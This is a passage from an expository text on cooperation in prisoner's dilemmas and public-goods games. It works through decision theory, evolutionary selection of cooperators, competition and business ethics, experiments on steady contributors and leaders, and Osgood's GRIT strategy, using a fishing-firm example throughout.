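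Lewis took the causal side. He thought it rational to defect no matter how alike the two partners are or how certain they are of deciding alike. The obvious objection is that people who reason like Lewis end up with a thousand dollars and the others with a million. Lewis replied in a later paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, that he has no choice about whether he gets the million, whether or not it is waiting. On this view, two copies that defect have each done the best they could, given that the other was going to defect anyway.

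The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thought Lewis's own comparison better supported the opposite conclusion. If someone has an exact double who must act as they do, throwing a stone guarantees that the double throws one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it just as good as true causation for getting things done. The causal theorist can accept the guarantee but deny that it is a reason to act, because the double's throw is caused by whatever made the two alike, not by the first person's throw.

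Neither side has persuaded the other about what one copy should do when it can decide only for itself. They agree on the facts, including that two copies who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. On either theory, someone designing both copies would make them cooperate, because the designer's decision causes both choices.

### How alike two reasoners must be

On the evidential view, A needs to know how likely B is to match it. Let *q* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. Holding back gives A an expected 3*q*. Overfishing gives it *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Holding back has the higher expected payoff when

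3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which means *q* > 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

If each firm is as likely to hold back as to overfish, this amounts to a correlation of 3/7, or about 0.43, between the two choices. A correlation of 0 would mean the choices were independent, and a correlation of 1 would mean they always matched. One can also read 0.43 as the chance that B decides by exactly the same reasoning as A, if B otherwise tosses a coin. The required correlation depends on how often firms hold back in general. If a share *m* of them do, it must exceed (1 + *m*)/(3 + *m*), which rises from one third when almost no firms hold back to one half when almost all do.

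In Lewis's version, it is enough for the two prisoners' choices to match 50.05 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than chance, because the temptation is a thousand dollars and the other prisoner's restraint could be worth a million. In the fishing table, the temptation is 1 or 2 and the other firm's restraint is worth 3 or 4. A weak resemblance between two parties can therefore matter when each could do the other a great deal of good by giving up little, but it hardly matters when the sacrifice is large.

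General similarity isn't enough to reach 71 per cent. Hofstadter's friends were bright people who read the same letter, yet two of them picked at random had made the same choice only 56 per cent of the time, roughly what you would expect if each had independently had a 30 per cent chance of cooperating. An individual might still have had close counterparts in the group. Suppose the six cooperators would have cooperated anyway. A defector, who got $43, would then have done better by switching only if at least nine of the other thirteen defectors had switched too. Each switcher would have got $45 if nine others had switched, but $42 if only eight had.

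One friend, Scott Buresh, came close to making this calculation. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and very accurately predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected because it paid about three times as much. He had used his first inclination as evidence about the others, but treated his final decision as if it were unrelated to theirs. It is hard for anyone in his position to know whether the decisions are related. If people with the same inclinations go on to decide differently, one person's final decision may be little evidence of another's.

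Similarity can also spread doubt. Hofstadter describes a stag hunt devised by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Wolf said he would press. A player who feels a slight hesitation about refraining, and assumes the other nineteen are similar, must conclude that they are hesitating too, which is a reason to hesitate more. A player should refrain only if the chance that all the others will is at least 10 per cent, which requires being almost 89 per cent sure of each one if they decide independently.

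The similarity argument has a further limit for a party thinking of going first, because it applies only when two parties face the same decision with the same information. If A ties up its boats where B can see them, B no longer faces the decision A faced. Unlike A, B knows what the other party has done and can choose between getting 3 and getting 5. Even a perfect copy of A might then overfish, because A itself might have done so in B's place. A would need some reason to think that its copy repays visible restraint, so it would be relying on reciprocity again.

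### Letting others see what kind of player one is

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a way to cooperate in a single round that doesn't require the players to meet again or to be alike. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the option that gives it the most. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. If people can read one another's dispositions, constrained maximisers get 3 each when they meet, while straightforward maximisers get 1. Gauthier concluded that a selfish person has reason to become a constrained maximiser.

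People are not transparent, so he asked how well they need to read one another. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other with probability *p*, and a straightforward maximiser fools one of them with probability *f*. With the fishing payoffs, a constrained maximiser expects 1 + *p* − *f*/2 from a random encounter and a straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 2*f*. Constrained maximisers do better if *p* is more than 2.5 times *f*. When only a tenth of the population is constrained, *p* has to be more than 6.5 times *f*, because constrained maximisers meet fewer of their own kind and more people who might fool them.

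The standard objection is that the advantage comes from *appearing* constrained. Once the other player has decided to cooperate, defecting still gives a better result, so someone who has adopted the disposition has the same reason as anyone else to abandon it then. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. People who reject this can still accept the conclusion for agents that can't change their minds, including firms that have bound themselves and the programs that read each other's code.

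Peter Danielson, who wrote programs to play as such agents, found that a slightly modified version of Gauthier's rule scored higher. His *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only if the other player would respond to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. It gets 3 from copies of itself and from constrained maximisers, as Gauthier's agent does. But it defects against an unconditional cooperator, since that player would cooperate anyway, and gets 5.

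## How selection removes cooperators, and when it does not

Somebody has to design an agent like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, but a behavior can also become common without anyone designing or choosing it, if those who behave that way earn more and therefore survive, expand or attract imitators. *Selection* is the process by which types that earn less shrink as a share of the population. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* explains that players need not be rational, as long as they pass their strategies to their offspring. Among firms, the "offspring" may be new branches or imitators.

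### How cooperators shrink

Suppose a share *x* of a large population of fishing firms always hold back (cooperators), while the rest always overfish (defectors). Each season, every firm shares a bay with one randomly chosen firm, and the two earn the payoffs in the original fishing table. A cooperator gets 3 if its partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, so it averages 3*x*. A defector gets 5 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, so it averages 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 4*x* + 1. Defectors therefore average 1 + *x* more than cooperators, which is a lead for any value of *x*.

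The *replicator equation* converts this gap into a rate of change. A type's share grows or shrinks in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population average:

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (cooperators' payoff − average payoff).

The average is *x* times the cooperators' payoff plus (1 − *x*) times the defectors' payoff. Substituting that into the equation gives

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff) = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*).

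This is negative for every *x* between 0 and 1, so the cooperators' share falls from any starting value in that range. The next table shows a season-by-season version, which multiplies each type's share by its payoff and divides the result by the average payoff.

| Seasons elapsed | Share of cooperators | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
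| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Selection removes the cooperators from this population even if nobody wants them gone or knows they exist. The defectors' payoff falls from 4.60 to 1.03 as they run out of cooperators to exploit. But they earn more than the cooperators at every stage, and only that difference affects each group's share of the population.

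In other games, selection need not lead to universal defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes Fisher's explanation of equal sex ratios. When one sex is rarer, its members have more grandchildren on average, so its share rises until the numbers are equal. Chicken works similarly. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperators earn more than defectors when they make up less than a third of the population and earn less when they make up more than a third, so their share settles at one third. In the stag hunt, the population moves towards full cooperation if more than half cooperate at the start, and towards full defection if less than half do. These thresholds are the same as those for Firm B's confidence in Firm A, but here they apply to the actual share of cooperators rather than B's estimate.

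### Cooperators who meet each other

These calculations assume that cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator. *Assortment* is the tendency of cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose each firm in the prisoner's dilemma meets one of its own type with probability *r*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Cooperators then earn 3*r* + 3*x*(1 − *r*) on average, and defectors earn 1 + 4*x*(1 − *r*).

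When cooperators are very rare, *x* is close to 0, so cooperators average 3*r* and defectors average 1. Cooperators can therefore invade a population of defectors if *r* is above one third. When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators average 3 and a rare defector averages 5 − 4*r*, so cooperators can resist invasion if *r* is above one half. If *r* is between one third and one half, the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. At *r* = 0.4, for example, a third of the firms cooperate.

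In general, cooperators gain ground if *r* is greater than (1 + *x*)/(3 + *x*). The same formula gave the correlation that an evidential decision theorist would need before cooperating with a similar reasoner. But under selection, cooperators who meet more cooperators earn more and spread whether or not their choice was rational.

Assortment can arise because firms that behave alike operate near each other, or because firms choose their partners. In Rockenbach's experiment, students could choose a group with others who accepted punishment. But assortment helps cooperators only if they also receive the benefits of each other's restraint. If ten firms that limit their catch have a bay to themselves, they can later catch the fish they spare. In an open sea, other fleets catch most of those fish, however much the ten firms trade with each other.

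### A small group of reciprocators

Cooperators can spread from a much smaller initial share when partners meet repeatedly. Suppose firms are paired at random and keep the same partner until the game ends, with a 0.9 chance of another round each time. Some play tit for tat and the rest always overfish. Tit for tat was worth trying for a single firm if its partner had more than a 1 in 17 chance of playing it too. With random pairing, that chance equals the share of firms playing tit for tat, so their share grows if it is above 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent, and shrinks if it is below.

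With a 0.7 chance of another round, reciprocators would need to make up more than 3 in 11 of the population to spread. A slight tendency to meet each other, measured by *r*, helps them a great deal. At a 0.9 chance of another round, a very rare group of reciprocators can spread if *r* is above 1/21, whereas firms that cooperate unconditionally in single encounters need an *r* above one third.

Unconditional cooperators can leave a fully cooperative population, including its reciprocators, vulnerable to defection. Once the defectors are gone, unconditional cooperators and reciprocators both earn 30, so selection no longer keeps unconditional cooperators rare and they may become common by chance. A new defector gets 14 from a reciprocator but 50 from an unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, the defector averages more than 30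 and defection starts to spread again.

### Losing in every group and gaining overall

The share of cooperators can fall in every group and still rise in the whole population. Suppose 200 firms work from two ports and each meets only firms from its own port. Each type's number in the next generation equals its current number multiplied by its average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperators before | Defectors before | Cooperators after | Defectors after | Cooperators' share |
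|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North port** | 90 | 10 | 243 | 46 | falls from 90% to 84% |
| **South port** | 10 | 90 | 3 | 126 | falls from 10% to 2% |
| **Both ports** | 100 | 100 | 246 | 172 | rises from 50% to 59% |

Defectors do better than cooperators in both ports. But the north port, where most firms cooperate, grows to 289 firms while the south port grows to only 129, which more than makes up for the cooperators' losses within each port. Biologists call this *group selection*.

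The groups have to differ a lot for the overall share of cooperators to rise. If the ports had started with 80 and 20 cooperators, that share would have fallen from 50 to 47 per cent. This is the assortment condition in another form. In the 90–10 case, a cooperator meets another cooperator 82 per cent of the time and a defector meets a cooperator 18 per cent of the time, so *r*, the difference, is 0.64. In the 80–20 case *r* is only 0.36, and it needs to be above 0.43 when half the population cooperates.

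The gain is also temporary if the ports stay separate. Cooperators would make up 64 per cent of all firms after two generations but less than half after four, because defectors would be taking over the north port too. For the gain to last, something has to keep bringing cooperators together in new groups. The gain also depends on the north port having room to grow. If each port could support only 100 firms, cooperators would make up about 43 per cent of the total after one generation, even though the north port had been more productive.

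### Survival without intent in business

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, applied the idea of selection to firms. He argued that under uncertainty, managers cannot know which decision will be most profitable, but firms that happen to make profits survive and those that make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them far-sighted when they were merely lucky. If the petrol stations moved to another road, different travellers could continue, although none of them had changed route.

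Alchian made the same point about wages. Suppose wages rise and no firm changes how much labour it uses. Firms that already use less labour now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. In the same way, an industry could become less scrupulous without any manager changing.

Firms also copy each other. Alchian compared the imitation of successful firms to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. But imitators can't always tell what made a firm successful. They might copy a firm's restraint when its profits came from a better harbour, or avoid restraint when a firm that practised it failed because of a bad loan.

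His requirement for survival is only that a firm make some profit and outperform its actual rivals, not that it maximize profit or beat perfect rivals. A cooperator with some other advantage may therefore survive despite the profit it gives up through restraint. How much it can give up depends on how much of that advantage it keeps under competition.

Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992), in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*, argue that firms in highly competitive markets find it very difficult to behave in socially desirable ways. Suppose a crate of fish costs 10 to land, including the return owners need to stay invested. If newcomers can easily enter the trade, they keep the price at 10. Nets that spare young fish add 0.50 to the cost of a crate. A firm that uses them must either charge 10.50 and lose its customers, or charge 10 and lose 0.50 on every crate.

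A McGraw Hill textbook describes a peach grower, Mr Manumoto, who takes pride in growing his fruit responsibly. Shoppers can't tell this by squeezing or smelling a peach, and they buy whatever is cheap, so he doesn't recover his extra costs. Baumol and Batey Blackman look for solutions within the market system, including changes to prices. In the fishing example, a charge of 0.60 on each crate caught with ordinary nets would make the careful firm the cheaper producer, so competition would favour it.

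### Does competition weaken scruples or only profits?

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes how competition can affect even owners who stay in business. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct but spend less on it when they are poorer, as they would on holidays. If rivals cut their costs by employing children, the market price falls and so does an ethical owner's income. The owner may then start hiring children too, without having become greedier.

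Shleifer's discussion of corruption shows that competition spreads some kinds of misconduct more than others. A firm that bribes a customs officer to overlook a tariff has lower costs than its honest rivals, and neither party has a reason to report the bribe. If an official instead demands a bribe for a permit the firm is already entitled to, the firm's costs rise and it has reason to complain. Competition between firms therefore encourages bribes that lower their costs, but not bribes that raise them. Competition for official posts can encourage both kinds when senior officials sell the posts, because the people who expect to collect the most in bribes can pay the most.

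Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, model suppliers who choose both their prices and how ethically to behave, and reach a different conclusion. When competition gets stronger, a supplier loses more sales by taking an ethical step that puts off customers. But it also earns less profit on each sale, so each lost sale matters less. Under certain conditions the two effects cancel exactly.

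To see why, suppose a supplier makes its product slightly more ethical and adjusts the price so that customers are just as willing to buy it as before. Its sales stay the same. For each unit sold, the supplier gains some satisfaction from behaving better, but it pays any extra production cost and gives up any revenue from the price change. If *a* is the level of ethics, the best choice is where

α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*).

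The left side is the value the supplier places on a small improvement in the ethics of one unit. The right side contains the extra cost and the price cut that customers require, which is negative if they will pay more for better conduct. The number of rivals appears on neither side. The result holds only if prices are flexible and both the suppliers' concern for ethics and the cost of ethical improvements are proportional to output.

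Suppose a fishing firm's owner values using the careful nets at 0.60 per crate, and customers don't care which nets the firm uses. The careful nets add 0.50 to the cost of each crate, so the owner prefers them. At a price of 13, the firm still makes plenty of money with the careful nets. If competition lowers the price to 10.20, the firm earns 0.20 per crate with ordinary nets and loses 0.30 with the careful ones. The owner still prefers the careful nets, because 0.60 of satisfaction minus the 0.30 loss is 0.30, which is more than 0.20. But the firm now loses money on every crate and can't continue unless someone covers the loss.

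Shleifer disagrees with Dewatripont and Tirole about whether an owner's willingness to pay for ethics falls as profits fall, but all three agree that willingness isn't enough when a firm can't break even. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, when competition is extremely strong and customers prefer the less ethical product, every supplier falls to the ethical level of the least ethical for-profit supplier. A single for-profit supplier can have this effect by entering a market that previously contained only non-profits.

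They cite evidence from hospitals that is consistent with this. Arnould and colleagues found that as non-profit hospitals faced more competition from for-profit ones, they gave financial results more weight when paying and replacing managers. Donors reduced their contributions in response. This is evidence about the hospitals' priorities, not a direct measure of how well they treated patients.

Fixed prices also change the result. If a regulator sets doctors' fees and patients want undeserved sick notes, a doctor who can't attract patients with a lower fee can attract them with laxer standards. More competition then lowers standards further. If customers prefer ethical products, fixed prices have the opposite effect, because suppliers compete by behaving better.

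### What lets a cooperator stay in business

Market power gives a firm profits it can spend on restraint. Shleifer notes that protests can discourage Nike from using child labour because its brand lets it charge more than an unknown shoemaker could. He also expects moral appeals to slow commercialisation most at universities with large endowments. Firms with many competitors can sometimes afford restraint too. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows that markets with many small firms need not be vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by specialising in niches.

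Customers can also cover the cost of cooperating, if they can tell which firms cooperate. If enough buyers will pay 10.60 for fish caught with careful nets, the firm that uses them makes a profit of 0.10 a crate. But the customers then face part of the dilemma, since each would benefit from healthier fish stocks even if only others paid the higher price. Besley and Ghatak (2007), in *Retailing public goods*, find that firms selling socially responsible products provide exactly as much of a public good as the standard model of voluntary contributions predicts. Ethical customers can therefore keep a cooperator in business while the public good remains far short of what is needed.

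Staff who care about a firm's conduct may accept lower wages or work harder. *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* reports higher labour productivity at firms that match their employees' gifts to charity. This suggests that some generosity can pay for itself, although productive firms may be better able to afford matching.

Owners, too, may accept lower returns. The economists Hart and Zingales argue that when shareholders care about a company's effects on others, maximising its market value may not serve their interests, and they propose letting shareholders vote on policies with such effects. An owner who will accept a return of 4 per cent when others demand 6 gives the firm a lower cost of capital than its rivals, and the saving might pay for the nets. That protection lasts only as long as the owner keeps the shares or sells them to a like-minded buyer.

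Evidence on how competition affects responsible firms is hard to interpret. Flammer (2015) points out that chief executives who think long-term may choose less competitive industries because they have more freedom there, and that established firms may use responsible conduct to keep newcomers out. A simple comparison between industries could therefore misidentify why a firm behaves well.

Finally, selection may be slow. In the earlier table, cooperators fell from 90 per cent to below half in four seasons because fishing was the firms' only income. If every firm also earned 100 a season from other business, the same fall would take about 130 seasons. Luck can also hide small differences for a long time. Alchian cites the mathematician Borel's calculation about two million Parisians who toss coins in pairs, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years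 of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival may therefore be poor evidence that its policies are profitable, and a cooperator may have years to seek new rules before its higher costs force it out.

Waiting for the market to reward good conduct is riskier. Shleifer thinks competition may improve ethics in the long run by making societies richer, but he doubts that a subcontractor who refuses to hire children can survive until shoppers start to care about child labor.

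### Losing money, losing imitators and leaving the field

A real cooperator can lose resources, others can become less likely to copy it, and its exit can leave the remaining population less cooperative. These effects can happen separately, but the replicator equation combines them and makes them all depend on payoffs. Because the shares of cooperators and defectors must add up to one, any fall in the cooperators' share raises the defectors' share by the same amount.

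A firm that holds back may *lose resources* without going out of business or changing how anyone else behaves. A firm with large reserves can lose 1 a season for years. The loss still matters because the firm could have spent the money on better boats or a campaign for a quota. A subsidy or a patient owner can cover the loss.

Whether others copy the firm depends on what they expect to earn from it. A restrained firm with a famous brand may be rich and still have no imitators, because its rivals don't have the brand. Another firm may lose a lot of money developing less destructive nets that everyone adopts once they are cheap. Giving money to a cooperator may not encourage others to copy it unless they can expect the same support.

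The effect of *exit* depends on who takes over the departing firm's customers, boats and staff. Suppose a cooperator lands 50 crates and its two overfishing rivals land 100 each. If the cooperator closes and nobody replaces its catch, the share of cooperators falls from one third to zero, but the total catch also falls from 250 crates to 200, so the firms do less damage overall.

### "If I stop, someone worse takes my place"

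People often defend staying in a harmful trade by pointing to what might happen if they left. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the "replacement logic". Their examples include arms exporters, who argue that if they refuse to sell to a dictator, he will buy weapons from someone else, and farmers who keep animals in cages, who argue that if they stopped, the country would import cheaper meat from less humane producers. The farmers' argument requires more evidence, because they claim that stopping would make things worse, while the exporters claim only that it would make no difference.

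The farmers' claim can be written as a condition. Let *h* be the harm a firm does per unit sold, *H* the harm per unit from whatever replaces it, and *s* the fraction of its sales that gets replaced. For every unit the firm stops selling, harm falls by *h* and rises by *sH*. Stopping makes things worse only if

*sH* > *h*.

A firm's departure increases total harm only if its replacements are harmful enough to outweigh the drop in sales. If rivals replace 60 per cent of the firm's sales, they must do over two-thirds more harm per unit than it did.

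The fraction replaced depends on buyers as well as rivals. When a firm stops selling, the price tends to rise, so some customers buy less and other producers sell more. If the two groups respond equally strongly, rivals replace half the lost sales, and the claim holds only if they are more than twice as harmful. In a fishery where every other firm has already filled an enforced quota, nobody can replace the catch, so *s* is zero. In an open fishery with many idle boats, *s* may be close to one. Customers may also switch to something other than a rival's product. Dewatripont and Tirole note that people who stop buying conventional electricity might use less energy or go back to burning coal or wood.

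The firm must also remain better than its replacement for as long as it stays. This is hard to reconcile with the first part of the claim, because the competition that makes a firm easy to replace also makes higher standards hard to keep. If the firm has to match its rivals to survive, *h* rises to *H*, and its leaving can't make things worse unless rivals more than replace its sales. The claim is most plausible for a firm with a protected advantage, such as loyal customers, that rivals could take over if it left but would use less responsibly.

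The calculation assumes that a cooperator's departure doesn't change how the remaining firms behave. But it can lead them to overfish, as in the ten-firm stag hunt, so the damage might be much greater than the departing firm's market share suggests. A public departure might instead persuade a regulator to act, and the damage would be smaller.

The belief that others will act badly can also be self-fulfilling. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which a participant could take 10 euros or give up the money to save a surplus laboratory mouse. In another version, eight participants made this choice, and the mouse survived only if all of them gave up the money. Many more people took the 10 euros in that version. Each could reasonably think that the mouse would die anyway because someone else would take the money. But for those who valued its life at more than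 10 euros, this was a weakest-link game. If all eight had valued it that much and trusted each other to refuse the money, none would have had a reason to take it.

A firm that stops fishing can sometimes influence whether another firm replaces it. If it sells its boats and licence to the highest bidder, the buyer will probably use them. But if the number of licences is fixed and firms may keep one without fishing, it can tie up its boats and keep its licence so that a worse firm can't take its place.

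## What experiments and history show about going first

In theory, selfish players repay cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma only if the cooperator will respond to what they do. But some people repay cooperation they could safely exploit, so we need experiments to find out how often going first works. The results depend on whether the cooperator faces one other person or several, and whether the cooperator will respond to being exploited.

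### Pacifists in two-person games

Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965), in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*, had people bargain with declared pacifists, and most took advantage of them. *Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) summarises three other two-person experiments from the 1960s with similar results. Solomon's participants found partners who always cooperated puzzling, and exploited them. Lave found that unconditional cooperation, which he called the "Gandhi strategy", worked at first, but people tended to switch to steady defection, the best reply in theory, once they realised nothing would provoke their partner. Deutsch and colleagues found that turning the other cheek eventually led to more defection than conditional cooperation did.

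### One steady giver among four

Weber and Murnighan suspected that larger groups would behave differently. They studied "consistent contributors," people who give in every round whatever the others do. They began with another team's data on 35 four-person groups that had played six rounds. In each round, a participant could keep 60 cents or spend it on a marker that paid 40 cents to every member of the group. Nine groups included at least one consistent contributor. In the last four rounds, the other members of those groups gave an average of 1.96 times, compared with 1.34 times in the remaining groups. The consistent contributors earned $7.45, the other members of their groups $8.08, and members of groups without one $5.93.

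Someone may have kept giving only because the others were generous, so these figures don't show that the consistent contributors caused the extra giving. Weber and Murnighan therefore ran two experiments with the same payoffs over 20 rounds, placing a confederate who gave in every round in randomly chosen groups. In one experiment, the confederate's companions gave in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds on average, compared with 7.0 in the control groups. In the other, people in groups with a consistent contributor gave in 11.0 of those rounds, compared with 4.0 in groups without one.

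Both comparisons exaggerate the effect because Weber and Murnighan removed cooperative groups from the controls after seeing how they had behaved. In the first experiment, they excluded a control group in which one student gave in the first 18 rounds. In the second, five of the nine control groups had somebody who gave in every round, and Weber and Murnighan counted these five as groups with a consistent contributor. Random assignment makes a comparison fair only if all the control groups stay among the controls. The published averages are detailed enough to redo both comparisons with these groups put back.

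| Average rounds in which a participant gave, out of the last 16 | With a confederate who always gave | All control groups |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| **Second experiment** | 11.1 | 8.9 |

The confederate still seems to have helped, but much less than the published comparisons suggest. With so few groups, chance could plausibly explain differences of this size.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of whether always giving was profitable. Each contribution cost the giver a net 20 units, and each extra contribution by someone else earned the giver 40. Over those 16 rounds, always giving earned about 13 units less than behaving like an average participant in the first experiment and about 125 more in the second. Total earnings over all 20 rounds were around 2,300 units or more. So unconditional cooperation was not ruinous in these groups, though it often was in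 pairs, but the evidence that it was profitable is weak.

In the second experiment, participants believed that the confederate was either a doctoral student or a part-time secretary. Groups gave in 12.3 rounds with the supposed doctoral student and 9.7 with the supposed secretary. All the participants who played with the consistently generous secretary ranked the secretary as the least influential member. Weber and Murnighan think consistent contributors increase cooperation by making it seem normal. People in groups with a consistent contributor did report more cooperative norms in this experiment, but they answered after playing, so their own giving may have shaped their answers.

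### Why a steady giver can stop a decline

Contributions in repeated public-goods games usually fall over time. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute this to free riders and to conditional cooperators, who tend to give slightly less than others do. The conditional cooperators filled in schedules showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, and only 11.9 per cent of their entries were higher than that average.

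In a simple model, one steady giver can keep others contributing. A group of four has one free rider and three conditional cooperators, each of whom gives 80 per cent of what the other three members gave on average in the previous round. If the conditional cooperators start by giving 10 tokens each, they give 5.3 in the next round, then 2.8, and so on towards zero. If someone who gives 20 tokens every round replaces one of them, the remaining two settle at about 7.3 tokens each, because the steady giver's contributions keep the average up.

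Whether going first leaves the steady giver better off depends on the return from the pot. With the Zurich return of 0.4 per token, the giver ends up with 13.8 tokens a round, less than the 20 it would have if nobody gave. With Weber and Murnighan's return of two-thirds and the same effect on the others, it ends up with 23.

Another data set that Weber and Murnighan analysed fits this pattern. It came from 108 economics students who played ten rounds over a month for course credit. When each token returned 0.75 to every member, about a third of the students gave something in every round, but only 9 per cent did when it returned 0.30. At both rates, the groupmates of these consistent givers gave more often than members of other groups, but they gave larger amounts only at the higher rate.

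The model relies on many people being conditional cooperators. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* explains that theories in which people give from simple altruism or for the pleasure of giving predict the same gift whatever others do, so an early giver would have no influence. But many people do respond to others. Thöni and Volk's *Conditional cooperation* (2018) combined 17 replications of the Zurich experiment, with more than 7,000 observations, and largely confirmed its results. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and unconditional giving above a minimal level was very rare.

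Some of this conditional cooperation may come from confusion. When Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people play against computers, so that nobody else could benefit, about half still gave more when the computers did. Conditional cooperators were also more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game. An early giver may therefore have less influence on people who know the situation well, such as firms that have competed for years.

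### Leaders who give before the others choose

In Weber and Murnighan's experiments, a consistent contributor chose at the same time as everyone else, so the others could respond only in the next round. In other experiments, a leader gives first and the rest see the gift before deciding. Levati, Werner Güth and others (2007) tested this in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, using groups of four over 16 rounds, with a return of 0.4 per token. Having a leader raised contributions, and letting the leader exclude members from the group raised them further. But when groups could choose whether to have a leader, they faced a second-order dilemma, and only a minority managed to install one, although groups with leaders did much better.

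*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the original data from 14 studies in which a leader contributed first. In each, the experimenters picked at least some leaders at random, so the results don't depend on what kind of person volunteers. Eleven studies, with 369 groups, also included groups without leaders. A leader raised average contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points of the endowment. Contributions still fell over time, but more slowly with a leader. The difference in the rate of decline was no longer statistically significant when one of the studies was left out.

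Leaders gave 60 per cent of their endowment on average and followers gave 48 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in groups without a leader. In a separate meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, Eichenseer (2023) likewise found that followers gave about 79 per cent of what the leader gave. If the pooled averages applied to the Zurich pot, a leader would finish a round with 24.3 tokens and a follower with 26.7, while each player in a group without a leader would finish with 24.5. Most of the benefit of leading therefore goes to the followers, which helps explain why few people want to lead.

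A leader's decision to give depends on how many followers they expect to do the same. Eisenkopf and Kölpin model players who can give either everything or nothing. With four players and a return of 0.4 to each player for every unit given, a leader who cares only about their own payoff should give if they expect more than half the followers to give too. Many people also dislike ending up with less than others. If being behind all the followers would feel as bad as losing 0.7 of the endowment, the leader would need to expect more than about two-thirds of them to give.

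Gürerk and others found that leaders raised contributions more by rewarding or punishing others than by setting an example, and that adding an example to either brought no further improvement. Kosfeld, in *The Role of Leaders in Inducing and Maintaining Cooperation*, concludes from laboratory and field experiments that leaders need to trust people who are already motivated, punish those who aren't, and attract more motivated people. An example alone mainly helps with people who are already willing to cooperate if others do.

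These findings help explain why pacifists failed in pairs while steady givers often did some good in groups. In a pair, a player who knows that their partner will always cooperate can exploit them without risk, because there is nobody else to fear. In a group, a conditional cooperator also worries about what the remaining members will do, and a steady giver provides some reassurance. The other members can also respond to each other, so defecting may have consequences even if the steady giver never retaliates.

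### Osgood's plan for gradual steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to go first without becoming an easy target. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he outlined a plan for the Cold War that he later called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side publicly announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small steps. It announces each step in advance, invites the other side to reciprocate, and carries out the step on schedule even if the other side has agreed to nothing. The steps must be easy to verify and must not weaken the first side's ability to retaliate. If the other side reciprocates, later steps can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first side resists just enough to restore the previous position, then continues to offer new steps.

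GRIT starts with unilateral cooperation and becomes conditional as it proceeds. Unlike tit for tat, it continues after one failure to respond, so it is more useful when both sides are already defecting. Two firms that play tit for tat after a season of mutual overfishing will overfish for ever. With GRIT, Firm A might announce that it will tie up a tenth of its boats next month and invite Firm B to do the same. If payoffs change in proportion, an unanswered step of this size reduces A's payoff by about 0.1 a season, compared with 1 for holding back completely.

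The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested the plan in the 1970s and 1980s by having people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against simulated opponents. Players generally cooperated more with an opponent that announced cooperative moves and then made them than with opponents that followed other strategies, including tit for tat. This supports the idea that explaining a step helps, since silent restraint can look like a mistake or a trick. But the simulated opponent always followed its script, and the players risked very little. A government receiving such an announcement has to consider whether it is deceptive and whether the other side's next leader will keep to it.

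### Two halts to nuclear testing

On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet authorities stopped jamming Western radio broadcasts. In early July, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which his government had rejected the year before. American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by all three countries, though they kept testing underground. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted the episode as a trial of gradual steps like those Osgood proposed.

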